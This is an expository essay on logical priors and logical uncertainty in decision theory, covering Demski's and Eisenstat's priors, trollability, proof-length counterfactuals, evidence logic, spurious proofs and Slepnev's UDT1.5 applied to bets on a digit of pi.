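Both constructions must check whether a new sentence contradicts the theory so far. If there is no contradiction, the search for one never ends. Appel (2018) notes in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that Demski's process would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop.

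Demski shows how to approximate the probability of a sentence A. A program adds random sentences to a theory one at a time and, after each addition, spends time t looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, it removes the last sentence. When the theory includes A or not-A, the program records which, increases t and starts again with an empty theory. The share of runs that end with A approaches A's true probability, because every contradiction can be found in a finite time, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows.

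While t is too small to calculate the digit, the program finds no contradiction between the axioms of Q and either "even" or "odd". If the grammar makes the two sentences equally likely, about half of the runs that contain Q will end with "even" and half with "odd". Demski points out that such a program treats a theorem it cannot yet prove exactly as it treats an unprovable sentence, weighting it by how well it fits everything else. The approximation therefore gives weight to T-even, which the exact prior does not.

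People also hold inconsistent beliefs without knowing it. Demski borrows an example from the philosopher Haim Gaifman. Mersenne believed that 2^67 − 1 is prime. Together with his beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1. The refutation came only in 1903.

However, the weight on T-even is temporary. As t grows, more runs detect the contradiction, and eventually almost none combine "even" with the axioms of Q. An agent that relied on the latest approximation would agree to the counterfactual bet before calculating the digit, then refuse to pay afterward.

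### Looking only for short contradictions

The workshop participants first tried to keep the construction but weaken the test. They would add an axiom whenever the resulting theory was locally consistent, meaning that it had no short contradictions, which a computer can check. T-even passes this test at any practical bound, so they hoped to get a distribution over all theories, including inconsistent ones.

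The process can get stuck, unable to add either a sentence or its negation. Suppose the bound is 1,000 lines and T is the theory so far. Adding A to T produces a contradiction in 700 lines, and adding not-A produces one in 800, so both additions fail the test. T must itself be inconsistent, since the first proof shows that T refutes A and the second shows that T refutes not-A. But T passed the test, because deriving the contradiction from T alone takes both proofs, or about 1,500 lines.

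Only inconsistent theories get stuck, because at least one of the two additions to a consistent theory will also be consistent. The workshop participants wanted to include inconsistent theories.

The local test is bound to block the process before it completes T-even. The process considers every sentence, including those that describe the state of the digit's calculation after each step. T-even proves that the first state is correct and denies the result of the last. If the process settled all the states in between, it would have to accept one state and reject the next at some point. But PA proves in a few lines that the accepted state leads to the rejected one. Any completion of T-even therefore contains a very short contradiction, even though the shortest contradiction in T-even itself may be astronomically long.

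The participants considered adjusting the earlier probabilities whenever the process got stuck, but gave up the idea because it seemed hard to guarantee that each statement's probability would settle instead of oscillating. The resource-limited version of Demski's prior in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* has a simpler way to avoid getting stuck. It works through a limited pool of sentences until it has added or ruled out each one. A sentence and its negation can both be ruled out, in which case their probabilities add up to less than 1.

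### Scoring complete theories

The second attempt was Slepnev's "quality" score, the share of local checks that a complete theory passes. A complete theory here is a list that marks every sentence as true or false. The list doesn't have to mark the consequences of its true sentences as true, so it can contain a contradiction without marking every sentence true.

The score works better for T-even than the first attempt did. A list that contains PA and "the digit is even" must have an error somewhere, but the error can be at an obscure step in the middle of the calculation that few checks will cover, whereas a list with PA and 0 = 1 is more likely to fail an obvious check.

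This can be applied to the counterfactual bet, where the predictor needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were different. Under the workshop's definition, A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" has the same quality as A. The idea is that the most consistent list containing A should also contain B.

The *Notes* use Con(PA) again to explain why this fails. PA plus Con(PA) is consistent, and so is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), so for each pair there is a list that contains both and has quality 1. PA itself also has quality 1. The definition therefore implies that PA counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that it isn't.

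This argument also applies to statements other than Con(PA). Whenever the best lists that contain A are tied and disagree about B, the definition makes A imply both B and not-B. An agent cannot compare its options if the same action counterfactually leads to both winning $10,000 and not winning it. At the workshop, Slepnev and Christiano went on to weight proofs by length, which doesn't require complete theories.

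### Treating the check as a random process

Two years later, Demski argued that an agent should never change its approximation of the logical prior. In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification* (2015), he describes Sandy, who wants to bet with Omega on digits of pi too distant for either to predict. The odds favour Sandy. Omega can predict her behaviour but can't force her to pay, so it offers a bet only if it expects her to pay when she loses. Sandy follows updateless policies, but she keeps improving her approximation. If she loses, the improved approximation excludes the case in which she would have won, so paying looks like a pure loss. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. Sandy would be better off if she had fixed her approximation at the start.

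But an agent that froze its approximation would never learn any mathematics. Demski therefore treats the result of each consistency check as an observation. In UDT, a policy already assigns an action to each possible observation, and here it would also assign one to each possible result of the check. The agent needs probabilities for those results, so it models the check as a random process. In Demski's example, the check returns "inconsistent" for a given set of sentences with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 1/2.

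If the initial weights treat the two parities alike, the best policies for the two bets are the combination that Slepnev wanted. In the counterfactual bet, the agent eventually receives a report that T-even is inconsistent. The best policy is to pay anyway, because the agent evaluates the policy by weights that it fixed before the report. In an ordinary bet on "even", the best policy is to wait for the same report and then decline.

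Demski expects any such model to be poor, and his own numbers support this. If a set of sentences has survived t steps, the probability that it will ever fail the check is 1/(2^t + 1). After ten steps this is below one in a thousand, but the contradiction in T-even may take more steps to find than there are atoms in the observable universe. The model also gives PA plus 0 = 1 the same initial chance of failing as T-even, so an agent that used it might agree to pay a predictor that had based the bet on whether 0 = 1. To improve the model, Demski suggests making a set of sentences more likely to fail when it gains a new member.

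A more basic difficulty is that consistency is itself a logical fact. Demski acknowledges that the proposal gets good probabilities for logic by starting with good probabilities for logic. He also anticipates the objection that Omega already relies on some notion of a counterfactual to predict what Sandy would do if she lost, and so may be forcing that notion on her.

### An adversary who tells only the truth

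If an agent does revise its probabilities as it learns theorems, someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can move its beliefs up and down forever without saying anything false. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves this for several kinds of prior. The simplest proof, which he credits mainly to Garrabrant, applies to any computable distribution that respects the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem a probability of zero.

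Let A be a sentence that the agent is unsure about. The adversary first looks for a theorem B to which the agent assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given A. Such a theorem must exist. If P(B given A) were above 1/2 for every theorem B, it would be below 1/2 for every sentence that the theory refutes. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing this probability, but a standard result in logic shows that no program that always gives an answer can separate them correctly.

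The adversary then reveals "if A, then B". This is true and provable, because B is a theorem. The agent must discard the possibility that A is true and B is false, which removes at least half the probability of A. It discards none of the probability that A is false. The odds on A therefore fall by at least half.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that one can cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

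The adversary can repeat the trick as often as it likes, and can raise the probability of A instead by applying the trick to not-A. In the counterfactual bet, the agent should pay as long as the odds on "even" are better than 1 to 100. An agent that starts at odds of 1 to 1 reaches 1 to 128 after seven such revelations and will then refuse to pay, although it has learned nothing that settles whether the digit is even.

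If a sentence is decidable, the agent will eventually see a proof or disproof, and the sentence's probability will stop changing. Until then, the agent can be almost certain of the wrong answer. Demski is less worried about adversaries than about agents misleading themselves, since an agent that searches for proofs in an unlucky order would have the same swings in probability. One suggestion, from a discussion at MIRI, was that the agent should consider how the adversary chooses its theorems, as one would with someone choosing which coloured balls to show. At the time, Demski did not know how to model this.

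### Eisenstat's prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that limits the adversary. Much like Demski's own prior, it draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive probability, and discards any that contradict the earlier ones. It differs from Demski's prior in two ways.

The test looks only for *propositional* contradictions, those that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone. It rejects "not p" after "p and q", but it accepts p and q together if showing that q rules out p takes an argument about numbers. A computer can always complete this test by going through the possible combinations of true and false, although the time needed grows exponentially. The process also never gets stuck, because at least one of A and not-A can always be added to a propositionally consistent set without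 making it inconsistent. The workshop's test lacked this property because it limited the length of the proofs.

The second change is in how the agent learns. Eisenstat reads the random sequence as the order in which the agent hears or proves things. When the agent learns that φ is a theorem, it updates on φ being the *next* sentence in the sequence, not just on φ being somewhere in it. Its probability for A is then the chance that A turns up if the random drawing continues from there.

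The prior avoids Garrabrant's argument because A could still be the next sentence drawn, however many implications the adversary has revealed, as long as A is propositionally consistent with what came before. Its probability therefore can't fall below μ(A), and by the same reasoning it can't rise above 1 − μ(not-A).

Inconsistent theories get weight under this prior. The axioms of Q are general statements about numbers, and propositional logic doesn't prevent them from appearing together with "the digit is even". They can also appear with 0 = 1 until the agent learns the theorem that 0 is not 1. If the creators supply every theorem they have proved so far and then stop, the prior will exclude 0 = 1 and leave the digit open. This is fairly close to Slepnev's idea of a distribution over theories that the creators haven't yet refuted. If the agent later learns that the digit is odd, the weight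 of "even" drops to zero, so the agent would still have to act on the earlier weights in the counterfactual bet.

The limits on the adversary are weaker than they may appear. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn presentation of the result, points out that the values of μ add to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a value above any threshold. In the counterfactual bet, the guarantee helps only if μ("even") is at least about 1%, and no more than about a hundred sentences can have a value that high.

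A form of the old trick still works for all the others. Suppose the adversary reveals "if the digit is even, then B", where B is a short theorem that the agent hasn't yet learned. Under the prior, the process will probably draw B or not-B before it draws either of the longer sentences about the digit. If it draws not-B, the digit can't be even. The revelation therefore cuts the probability of "even" roughly in half, and six such revelations would reduce it from 1/2 to about 1/128.

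Eisenstat's second result, though, is that the probability of every sentence converges as the agent learns more theorems, even if the agent never learns whether the sentence is true. This is because the adversary will run out of short theorems. The proof uses a large but finite set of sentences that will never be settled, chosen so that the process will almost certainly settle A before it draws any unsettled sentence outside the set. Because the sentences in the set can be assigned true and false in only finitely many ways, the agent eventually learns every relation among them that it ever will. After that, new theorems can hardly affect A.

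The limit depends only on which theorems the agent learns, not on the order in which it learns them. If it learns every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over the complete theories that extend PA. This distribution gives T-even no weight, as in Fallenstein and Christiano's construction. The result also does not establish how long the swings will last. The probabilities during the swings are the ones that matter to an agent that has to decide whether to pay before it can calculate the digit.

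The agent also does not learn to recognise an adversary. One commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* compares it to someone who watches another person pick blue block after blue block from a mixed pile and still expects the next block to be random. Logical induction, which is based on a market in sentences, is also immune to this kind of manipulation, but its beliefs are not exactly a Bayesian distribution.

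Appel objects that Eisenstat's test is too strong in one respect, because an agent with this prior must be certain of the answer to any puzzle that involves only "and", "or" and "not", even one too large for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The test is also too weak, since it misses obvious contradictions in arithmetic. Appel therefore proposes that the agent learn its own tests. It would draw small programs at random, each of which accepts or rejects sequences of sentences within a time limit, and keep those that accept everything it has learned so far.

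Appel soon found a problem with this proposal. A learned test can work well for a long time and then reject both a sentence and its negation, which is how the workshop's first attempt failed in 2013. The proposal discards any test that does this, so an agent that looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that even its best tests will one day stop applying. Appel considered letting the process halt at such points and rescaling the remaining probabilities, but thought there might be a more elegant solution.

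## Weighing proofs by length inside an inconsistent theory

In its first two attempts at a logical prior, the workshop looked for contradictions in whole theories. In the third, Slepnev and Christiano compared individual proofs. T-even proves "even" in one line, but it also proves "odd", which requires a very long calculation. If short proofs count for more than long ones, T-even supports "even" far more strongly than "odd".

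### Arrows between sentences

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts with an ordinary theory such as PA. A program generates random strings of symbols, with longer strings less likely, and discards every string that is not a valid proof. Many of the remaining strings prove statements of the form "X implies Y", which Slepnev pictures as arrows from X to Y. The random process gives every arrow a weight, and implications with short proofs get most of the weight.

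Let A be the agent's program and U the world program. To find out what would happen if the agent returned a, take only the arrows that start at "A() = a" and end at a sentence of the form "U() = something". The conditional probability of a utility u is its share of them:

P(U() = u | A() = a) = (weight of arrows from "A() = a" to "U() = u") / (weight of arrows from "A() = a" to any "U() = …")

For a given action, these shares add up to 1. If the agent returns a, PA can prove only the true utility, which therefore gets probability 1. If the agent returns something else, "A() = a" is false and PA proves that it implies every utility, so the shares depend on the lengths of the proofs. Suppose only two proofs matter, a 40-bit proof that the action implies a utility of 10 and a 50-bit proof that it implies a utility of 0, and each extra bit halves a proof's weight. The utility of 10 is then 1,024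 times as probable as the utility of 0.

Slepnev had first thought of giving each implication a probability based on the length of its own proof. In a complicated problem, though, all the relevant proofs may be long, which would make all the probabilities tiny. Dividing each probability by their total solves this. This division also looked to him like Bayes' theorem, and drawing proofs at random makes it a real application of the theorem. He compares it to how a mathematician who expects a certain method to prove an open statement tries the obvious versions without success and becomes less confident that the statement is true.

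This method works even if the theory is inconsistent. A share is well defined if its denominator is finite and greater than zero. The denominator is finite because the weights of all the proofs sum to at most 1. It is greater than zero if there is at least one relevant arrow, and an inconsistent theory has an arrow from every sentence to every other. Explosion made it useless to ask what T-even proves, but here it guarantees that the share is defined. A consistent theory can leave a share undefined. For example, if the world program never stops, PA may prove nothing about what it returns.

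An agent can also estimate a share to any precision from a finite number of proofs. It chose the distribution over strings, so it knows the total weight of strings longer than any given length. Once that weight is small compared with the weight of the arrows it has found, longer proofs can hardly change the estimate.

### The digit by proof length

Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Squark (2014), in *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, gives a version for single sentences, which she credits to Slepnev. It writes each proof as a string of bits, using a code in which no proof's string is the beginning of another's. A sequence of coin flips then produces a given proof of l bits with probability 2^−l, and the probability of a sentence s is

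P(s) = (weight of proofs of s) / (weight of proofs of s or of not-s).

Suppose a theory has one proof of s, of 10 bits, and one proof of not-s, of 14 bits. Then

P(s) = 2^−10 / (2^−10 + 2^−14) = 16/17, or about 0.94.

Only the difference in length matters, so proofs of 1,010 and 1,014 bits would give the same result. Each additional bit in the proof of not-s would double the odds on s.

In T-even, "the digit is even" is an axiom, so its proof is a single line. That line might take a few thousand bits to write out in full, since it has to define pi. The only known way to prove "the digit is odd" is to calculate the digit, which would take more than 10^80 bits. P(even) in T-even is therefore too close to 1 to be distinguished from it by any calculation. The same is true of P(2 + 2 = 4), because the shortest known disproof of 2 + 2 = 4 in T-even also requires calculating the digit.

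Weighing proofs by length deals with the naive bettor's $1 billion. T-even proves that the bettor wins it, but only by calculating the digit, finding a contradiction and applying explosion. The proof that the bettor wins the advertised prize is shorter because it needs only the terms of the bet. As long as the possible payoffs are bounded, the absurd ones add practically nothing to the expected value.

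Proof lengths also distinguish T-even from PA plus 0 = 1, although the two are equivalent in classical logic. In the second theory, a contradiction takes a couple of lines, and any sentence follows in another line or two. Except for sentences with very short proofs of their own, each sentence and its negation therefore have proofs of almost the same length. Any remaining preference between them comes from the notation, so the theory gives no useful guidance, which is the result we want. For example, if "not" takes three bits and the sentence appears once in its proof, then s is eight times as likely as not-s, and P(s) is 8/9.

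The method does not, however, give an ignorant agent the probability of one half it wants. PA is consistent and proves that the digit is odd, so P(odd) in PA is exactly 1, however long the proof. The same holds in T-odd. To get one half, the agent has to average the results from T-even and T-odd with equal weight. The agent can use proof lengths to set probabilities inside each theory, but it must get the weights of the theories from somewhere else.

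### Evidence for and against

Squark generalises the ratio into what she calls evidence logic. For each sentence s, certain texts count as evidence for or against it. A piece of evidence v has a length l(v), a strength between 0 and 1, and an *energy function* e_v(q), which measures how badly a probability q fits that evidence. The total energy adds these up, giving long evidence less weight:

E(q) = Σ 2^−l(v) · e_v(q)

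Each energy function is continuous and convex (it never curves downward), so their total is too. The total therefore reaches its lowest value at a single point or along an interval. The ends of this interval, Pmin(s) and Pmax(s), replace the single probability.

A proof of s has strength 1 and energy (1 − q)², which is zero at q = 1. A proof of not-s has strength 1 and energy q². With the two proofs from the earlier example as the only evidence,

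E(q) = 2^−10 (1 − q)² + 2^−14 q².

Multiplying by 2^14 gives 16(1 − q)² + q². Its slope is zero where 16(1 − q) = q, so q = 16/17, the same as before. In general, if the proofs of s have total weight a and the proofs of not-s have total weight b, the minimum is at q = a/(a + b). Evidence logic therefore gives the same value as the ratio whenever proofs are the only evidence.

The lowest energy is above zero in this example because the two proofs conflict. Squark believes the lowest energy is always zero in a consistent theory. With no evidence either way, the energy is zero for every q, so the interval runs from 0 to 1, while the simple ratio would be zero divided by zero.

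Kosoy mainly wanted an agent that could trust other agents who reason as it does. Her example is Lucy, a program that acts only when it can prove that an action is good. Lucy is considering rewriting itself as Lucy2 but can't foresee everything Lucy2 will do, so it tries to argue in general terms that Lucy2's actions will be good because Lucy2 acts only on proofs and whatever has a proof is true. *Löb's theorem* blocks this argument. It states that if a theory containing PA proves "if s is provable in this theory, then s", it also proves s. A consistent theory therefore can't prove that its own proofs are reliable in general, because it would then prove every sentence. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which s is 0 = 1.

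One could give Lucy a new rule that lets it conclude s from a proof that PA proves s. But Lucy would then be using a stronger theory, and would have no way to trust proofs that used the new rule. Each further rule would leave the same problem for proofs that used it.

Evidence logic replaces the rule with a weaker one. Evidence that Pmin(s) is at least p counts as evidence for s, and so does evidence against the claim that Pmin(s) is below p. Evidence that Pmax(s) is at most p counts against s, as does evidence against the claim that Pmax(s) is above p. Evidence that Pmin(s) ≥ p pushes q up only as far as p. Its energy is (q − p)² times the strength of the evidence when q is below p, and zero otherwise.

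Suppose the 10-bit proof in the example proves "Pmin(s) ≥ 0.9" instead of s. The quantity to minimise is then 16(0.9 − q)² + q², which is smallest at q = 14.4/17, or about 0.85. This indirect evidence counts for almost as much as the proof of s did, and its strength as evidence for s is 0.9. If the agent had evidence of strength 0.9 for "Pmin(s) ≥ 0.9" rather than a proof, that evidence would have a strength of 0.81 as evidence for s.

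When a commenter questioned whether strong evidence of strong evidence is itself strong evidence, Kosoy pointed to this multiplication. Lucy could learn that Lucy2 had strong evidence that an action was good, and treat that as somewhat weaker evidence for the action, without having to prove that Lucy2 was right. Another commenter, Manfred, suspected that Löb's theorem would cause trouble again if the agent also had an axiom that any sentence s with Pmin(s) = 1 is true. The clauses do not include that axiom, and they change the energy of s without making s a theorem. Still, Kosoy describes her analysis of Lucy as very sketchy, and she does not prove that the resulting probabilities would be high enough for Lucy to act on.

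Less than a month later, she gave up part of the scheme in a follow-up, *Logical thermodynamics*. She writes that she sees no reason why evidence logic should satisfy P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ), as coherent probabilities do. She also acknowledges that the first version assigns no uncertainty to a distant digit of pi in a consistent theory.

The follow-up averages every probability assignment p that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", weighting each by e^(−E(p)/τ), where E(p) is its energy and the designer chooses the temperature τ. When τ is near zero, only the assignments with the least energy matter. At higher temperatures, evidence of l bits hardly matters if 2^−l is much smaller than τ, so a simple sentence with only very long evidence would have a probability near one half. This would let an agent be unsure of the digit's parity in PA itself, without splitting its weight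 between T-even and T-odd. But the average runs over infinitely many dimensions, and Kosoy had not shown that it exists.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Additivity also fails without the energy functions. In PA plus 0 = 1, the notation alone gave a typical sentence a probability of 8/9, so the ten possible values of the digit would each get about 8/9, for a total of almost nine.

*Counterfactual Induction*, which develops proof lengths into a way of reasoning about impossible worlds, shows that small corrections won't remove this problem. Suppose exactly one of four events must happen, and for every group of one, two or three events, the proof lengths give a value of about one half to the claim that the one that happens is in that group. Each event belongs to three of the four groups of three, so any probability distribution must give those four claims a total of 3. The values from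 the proof lengths total only about 2.

The same post considers a different measure, based on how much a sentence helps to produce a contradiction. It divides the length of the shortest disproof of φ in a theory by the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction in the theory alone. In T-even, "the bettor wins $1 billion" would score near 0, because it quickly contradicts the terms of the bet. But a sentence that doesn't help to shorten the proof of a contradiction scores 1, and its negation may too. PA's consistency is probably an example, since neither it nor its negation seems to help anyone calculate a digit of pi.

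*Counterfactual Induction* requires the values of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1, but the value of "φ or ψ" can be anything up to the sum of the separate values. Such numbers can still rank outcomes, but an agent needs probabilities that add up to 1 to calculate an expected utility. The arrow shares provide these by dividing by the total for a fixed list of outcomes. But if the agent merged two outcomes into one, the share of the merged outcome might differ from the sum of the two original shares.

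### Length depends on the code

The length of a proof depends on the code used to write it. Changing the code leaves the ratio of the proofs' weights the same if every proof becomes longer by the same number of bits, but a new code may lengthen some proofs more than others. A code that swapped the two lengths in the example would change P(s) from 16/17 to 1/17. In T-even, the gap between one line and 10^80 bits is so large that no ordinary change of notation would close it.

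A more drastic change of code would matter even there. Squark compares the weighting to Solomonoff induction, which predicts data by giving more weight to shorter programs that could have produced it. Suppose a code let someone describe a proof by giving a program that prints it. Short programs can have enormous outputs, so a program that prints the whole calculation of the digit might take only a few thousand bits, and T-even would then contain a contradiction of about that length. Proofs by explosion would compete in weight with ordinary proofs about any agent complicated enough to need a longer proof. To keep T-even usable, the code must make every line of a proof add to its length, even if the lines follow a simple pattern. Kosoy told a commenter that there was more to say about the choice of code and that she hoped to write about it later.

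The weights also depend on the number of proofs. Sixteen different 14-bit proofs weigh as much as one 10-bit proof, so if not-s had sixteen of them, P(s) would drop from 16/17 to one half. The sixteen might all contain the same argument, because a proof stays valid when someone reorders lines that do not depend on each other, or pads it by repeating a line or adding an irrelevant axiom. Padding at the start increases the weight of every proof by the same factor, which cancels out. But a long proof has more places for padding in the middle, so padding favours the side with the longer proofs.

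Counting only the shortest proof on each side avoids this problem. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* does so, and it also uses the lengths themselves instead of powers of 2. If d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from some axioms, the value of φ is

ν(φ) = d(not-φ) / (d(not-φ) + d(φ)).

For proofs of 10 and 14 bits, this is 14/24, or about 0.58, compared with 0.94 under the exponential weighting. Neither number seems to me better justified as the probability of s. When one proof is astronomically longer than the other, as in T-even, the two formulas give nearly the same result.

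A contradiction limits how confident this valuation can be. If some axioms lead to a contradiction in 1,000 lines, every sentence has a proof not much longer than that, so a theorem with a 500-line proof can score no more than about two thirds. The post mentions naive set theory, which assumed that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it that takes only a few lines, so the valuation must stay close to one half. Yet mathematicians had used the theory mostly sensibly before they noticed the contradiction. The axioms determine the shortest contradiction, but an agent's ignorance depends on which contradictions it has found. If the digit had a short proof that nobody had thought of, T-even would be much less useful by this measure, even though it would look the same to the people using it.

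Finding the proofs takes a lot of computation in any case. A random sequence of bits begins with a given 10-bit proof about once in 1,024 tries. For a 100-bit proof, it would take about 10^30 tries, and formal proofs of interesting statements are far longer. An agent can ignore all evidence above some length D, but Squark concedes that the time required still grows exponentially with D. The cut-off barely affects the estimate of P(even) in T-even, which would be exactly 1 instead of very slightly less because the search would never reach the calculation. The larger problem is that the agent doesn't have enough computing time to find the ordinary proofs about itself and the predictor.

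### Spurious proofs

The arrows were meant to solve a problem that arises even in PA. If the agent returns 1, PA can prove this by tracing the agent's program, so PA also proves that if the agent returns 2, it earns a billion dollars, and that if it returns 2, it earns nothing. These *spurious proofs* give no information about the consequences of returning 2, because they work only by first showing that the agent doesn't return 2. A natural proof substitutes 2 for the agent's output in the world program and computes what the program returns.

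*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* relies on natural proofs being shorter than spurious ones because they don't have to simulate the whole agent. This is plausible when the agent thinks for a long time and the world program is simple. But if the agent's choice is obvious from a few lines of its code, a spurious proof may be just as short.

The axiom of T-even creates short spurious proofs of its own. In the counterfactual bet, the predictor pays in the even case if the agent would have paid in the odd case. But T-even refutes "the digit is odd" in one step, so it can prove in a few lines that the agent would pay if the digit were odd, and just as quickly that the agent would refuse. A predictor that drew its arrows from T-even could not tell from these proofs what the agent would do. It would have to draw them from PA or T-odd, or run the agent on the message that the digit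 is odd.

Even outside such cases, a short proof may give the wrong answer. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ would have been true if φ had been. Sam Eisenstat answered him in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, the world program returns 5 if the agent returns 2. If the agent returns 1, the world program returns 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent looks for a proof in PA that returning 1 gives 10. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 2 if it doesn't.

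Since PA is consistent, one would expect returning 1 to give 10. But PA proves that it gives 0:

1. Let H be the claim that the agent returns 1 and the result is not 0. If H is true, PA must be consistent, because otherwise the result would be 0.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that returning 1 gives 10. PA can also check the successful search, so it proves that the agent returns 1.
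3. PA therefore proves that the agent returns 1 and gets 10, and so it proves H.
4. Adding a theorem to a consistent theory can't make it inconsistent. PA plus H is therefore consistent.
5. This whole argument takes place inside PA plus H, so PA plus H proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes H, which means that if the agent returns 1, the result is 0.

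The agent never finds the proof it searches for, so it returns 2 and gets 5. Eisenstat also gives a version in which the agent searches only proofs up to length n. PA can then prove that returning 1 gives 10, because running the agent shows that it returns 2, and the false premise that it returns 1 implies anything. That proof must be longer than n, while the proof that returning 1 gives 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Weighting by length therefore puts nearly all the weight on the wrong answer, 0, since the expected answer, 10, has a long spurious proof.

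Eisenstat locates the error in the second step, which reasons from the agent's action back to the search that caused it. The inference is valid, but it is the wrong way to work out what an action would cause. In a causal diagram, one would cut the links between the action and its causes before changing the action, but Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logic.

The same thing can happen with the digit of pi. Suppose an agent is offered the ordinary bet on "even", and its program calculates the digit and accepts only if it is even. The digit is odd, so the agent declines. Accepting would have lost $100. But there is a fairly short proof in PA that if the agent accepts, it wins, because it accepts only when its calculation gives "even" and the calculation is correct. A proof in PA that accepting would lose money has to include the calculation of the digit, which makes it longer. An observer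 who trusted the shorter proof would conclude that the agent had turned down $10,000.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the idea by adding as axioms the facts that should stay fixed. In Eisenstat's example, these are that PA is consistent and that the agent returns 1. Together these are inconsistent, but they give a very short proof that the result is 10. The proof that the result is 0 still has to go through Gödel's second theorem and is longer. According to a later note on the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. In the bet, the equivalent repair would add the axiom that the digit is odd, which gives a short proof that accepting loses $100. But an agent that hasn't calculated the digit doesn't know to add this axiom.

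## A decision algorithm that sums over theories

An agent can use proof lengths to get usable probabilities within T-even and within T-odd, but it still has to combine the two theories to choose an action. The obvious method is to estimate what each action would earn in each theory and average the results. With equal weights, paying in the counterfactual bet is worth $4,950, so the agent pays.

The same method fails on an ordinary bet that the digit is even, with the same stakes. Accepting again averages $4,950 and declining earns nothing, so the agent accepts. The digit is odd, so it loses $100. This happens even if the agent has time to calculate the digit first, because its weights on the theories stay fixed whatever it calculates. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, Slepnev treats this as the last problem to fix in the workshop's third attempt. He solves it by having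 the agent choose a program instead of an action.

### Dai's UDT2

Wei Dai had proposed this change in January 2011 under the name UDT2, in a message he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. He was working on a different problem, in which two UDT agents play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The first agent has 10^100 computing steps and the second has vastly more. While working out the consequences of its options, the second agent will probably simulate the first and discover its move. The first agent's move then looks fixed, so the second defects.

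Dai thought that the first agent should turn itself into a program K instead of choosing a move. K simulates both original agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. If the second agent simulates the first, it finds that the first becomes K and that K will defect unless the second agent also becomes K, so its best option is to become K.

In UDT2, unlike earlier versions of UDT, the agent chooses among the programs it could become, and it considers how long it spends deciding as well as what it decides. Dai imagined interrupting the agent's mathematical reasoning at intervals to ask which program it should become, with "keep thinking" as one of the choices. He left the exact formulation open, and when he reposted the message he said he was not very happy with the idea.

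Slepnev adopted only the first change. He called his algorithm UDT1.5 because he didn't want to use up a whole version number on something that might turn out to be wrong.

### How UDT1.5 chooses

The designer supplies a world program U, which returns a utility, and a list of theories T1, T2, and so on, with weights w1, w2, and so on. The theories may be incomplete or inconsistent. The agent A then does two things:

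1. It searches for a program B that comes close to maximizing the expected value of U, supposing that A runs B.
2. It runs B and returns whatever B returns.

The probabilities in the first step come from the random proofs, or arrows, of the previous section. Draw a theory according to the weights, then draw a valid proof in that theory, with short proofs more likely. Keep the proof only if it shows that "if A runs B, then U() = u" for some utility u. The probability of each utility is its share of the proofs kept:

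P(U() = u | A runs B) = Σ wᵢ · Wᵢ(B, u) / Σ wᵢ · Wᵢ(B)

Here Wᵢ(B, u) is the chance that a random valid proof in Tᵢ shows that running B gives utility u, and Wᵢ(B) is the chance that it shows that running B gives some utility, whatever the value. Both sums run over the theories.

If A receives an input, it passes the input to B, which then acts as a policy. Slepnev notes that if PA is the only theory on the list, the algorithm seems to give the same answers as earlier versions of UDT.

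### The same weights in two bets

Suppose T-even and T-odd each have a weight of one half, and B has time to calculate the digit, although the designers did not. The first case is an even-money bet in which the agent may stake $100 on either parity.

If A runs "bet on even", T-even uses its axiom that the digit is even to prove in a few lines that the bet wins $100. T-odd proves as quickly that the bet loses $100, so the average is zero. Betting on odd also averages zero, because the two theories' results are reversed.

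If A runs "calculate the digit, then bet on the result", PA can prove, without running the code, that it returns the correct parity, much as a mathematician can prove that a multiplication routine works without multiplying anything. It follows that the program bets on the true parity and wins $100. This proof uses neither of the special axioms, so it is available in both theories, and the average is $100. A therefore chooses this program, which calculates that the digit is odd, bets on odd and actually wins.

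In the counterfactual bet, U must also contain the predictor. Suppose that, as Nesov proposed in 2009, the predictor handles the even case by replacing the result of the agent's parity test with "odd" and running the altered program to see whether it pays.

If A runs "pay", T-odd proves that the predictor asks for the money and the agent loses $100. T-even proves that the predictor runs its forecast. The program pays in that forecast because it has no parity test to overwrite, so the agent receives $10,000.

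Now suppose A runs "calculate the digit and refuse if it is odd". T-odd proves that the calculation gives "odd", so the agent refuses and gets nothing. T-even proves that the calculation would give "even", but the predictor overwrites this result, so the altered program refuses and the predictor awards no prize.

| Bet | Program | T-odd | T-even | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Bet on even | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
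| Straight | Bet on odd | $100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Straight | Calculate, then bet on the result | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Counterfactual | Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Counterfactual | Calculate, refuse if odd | $0 | $0 | $0 |

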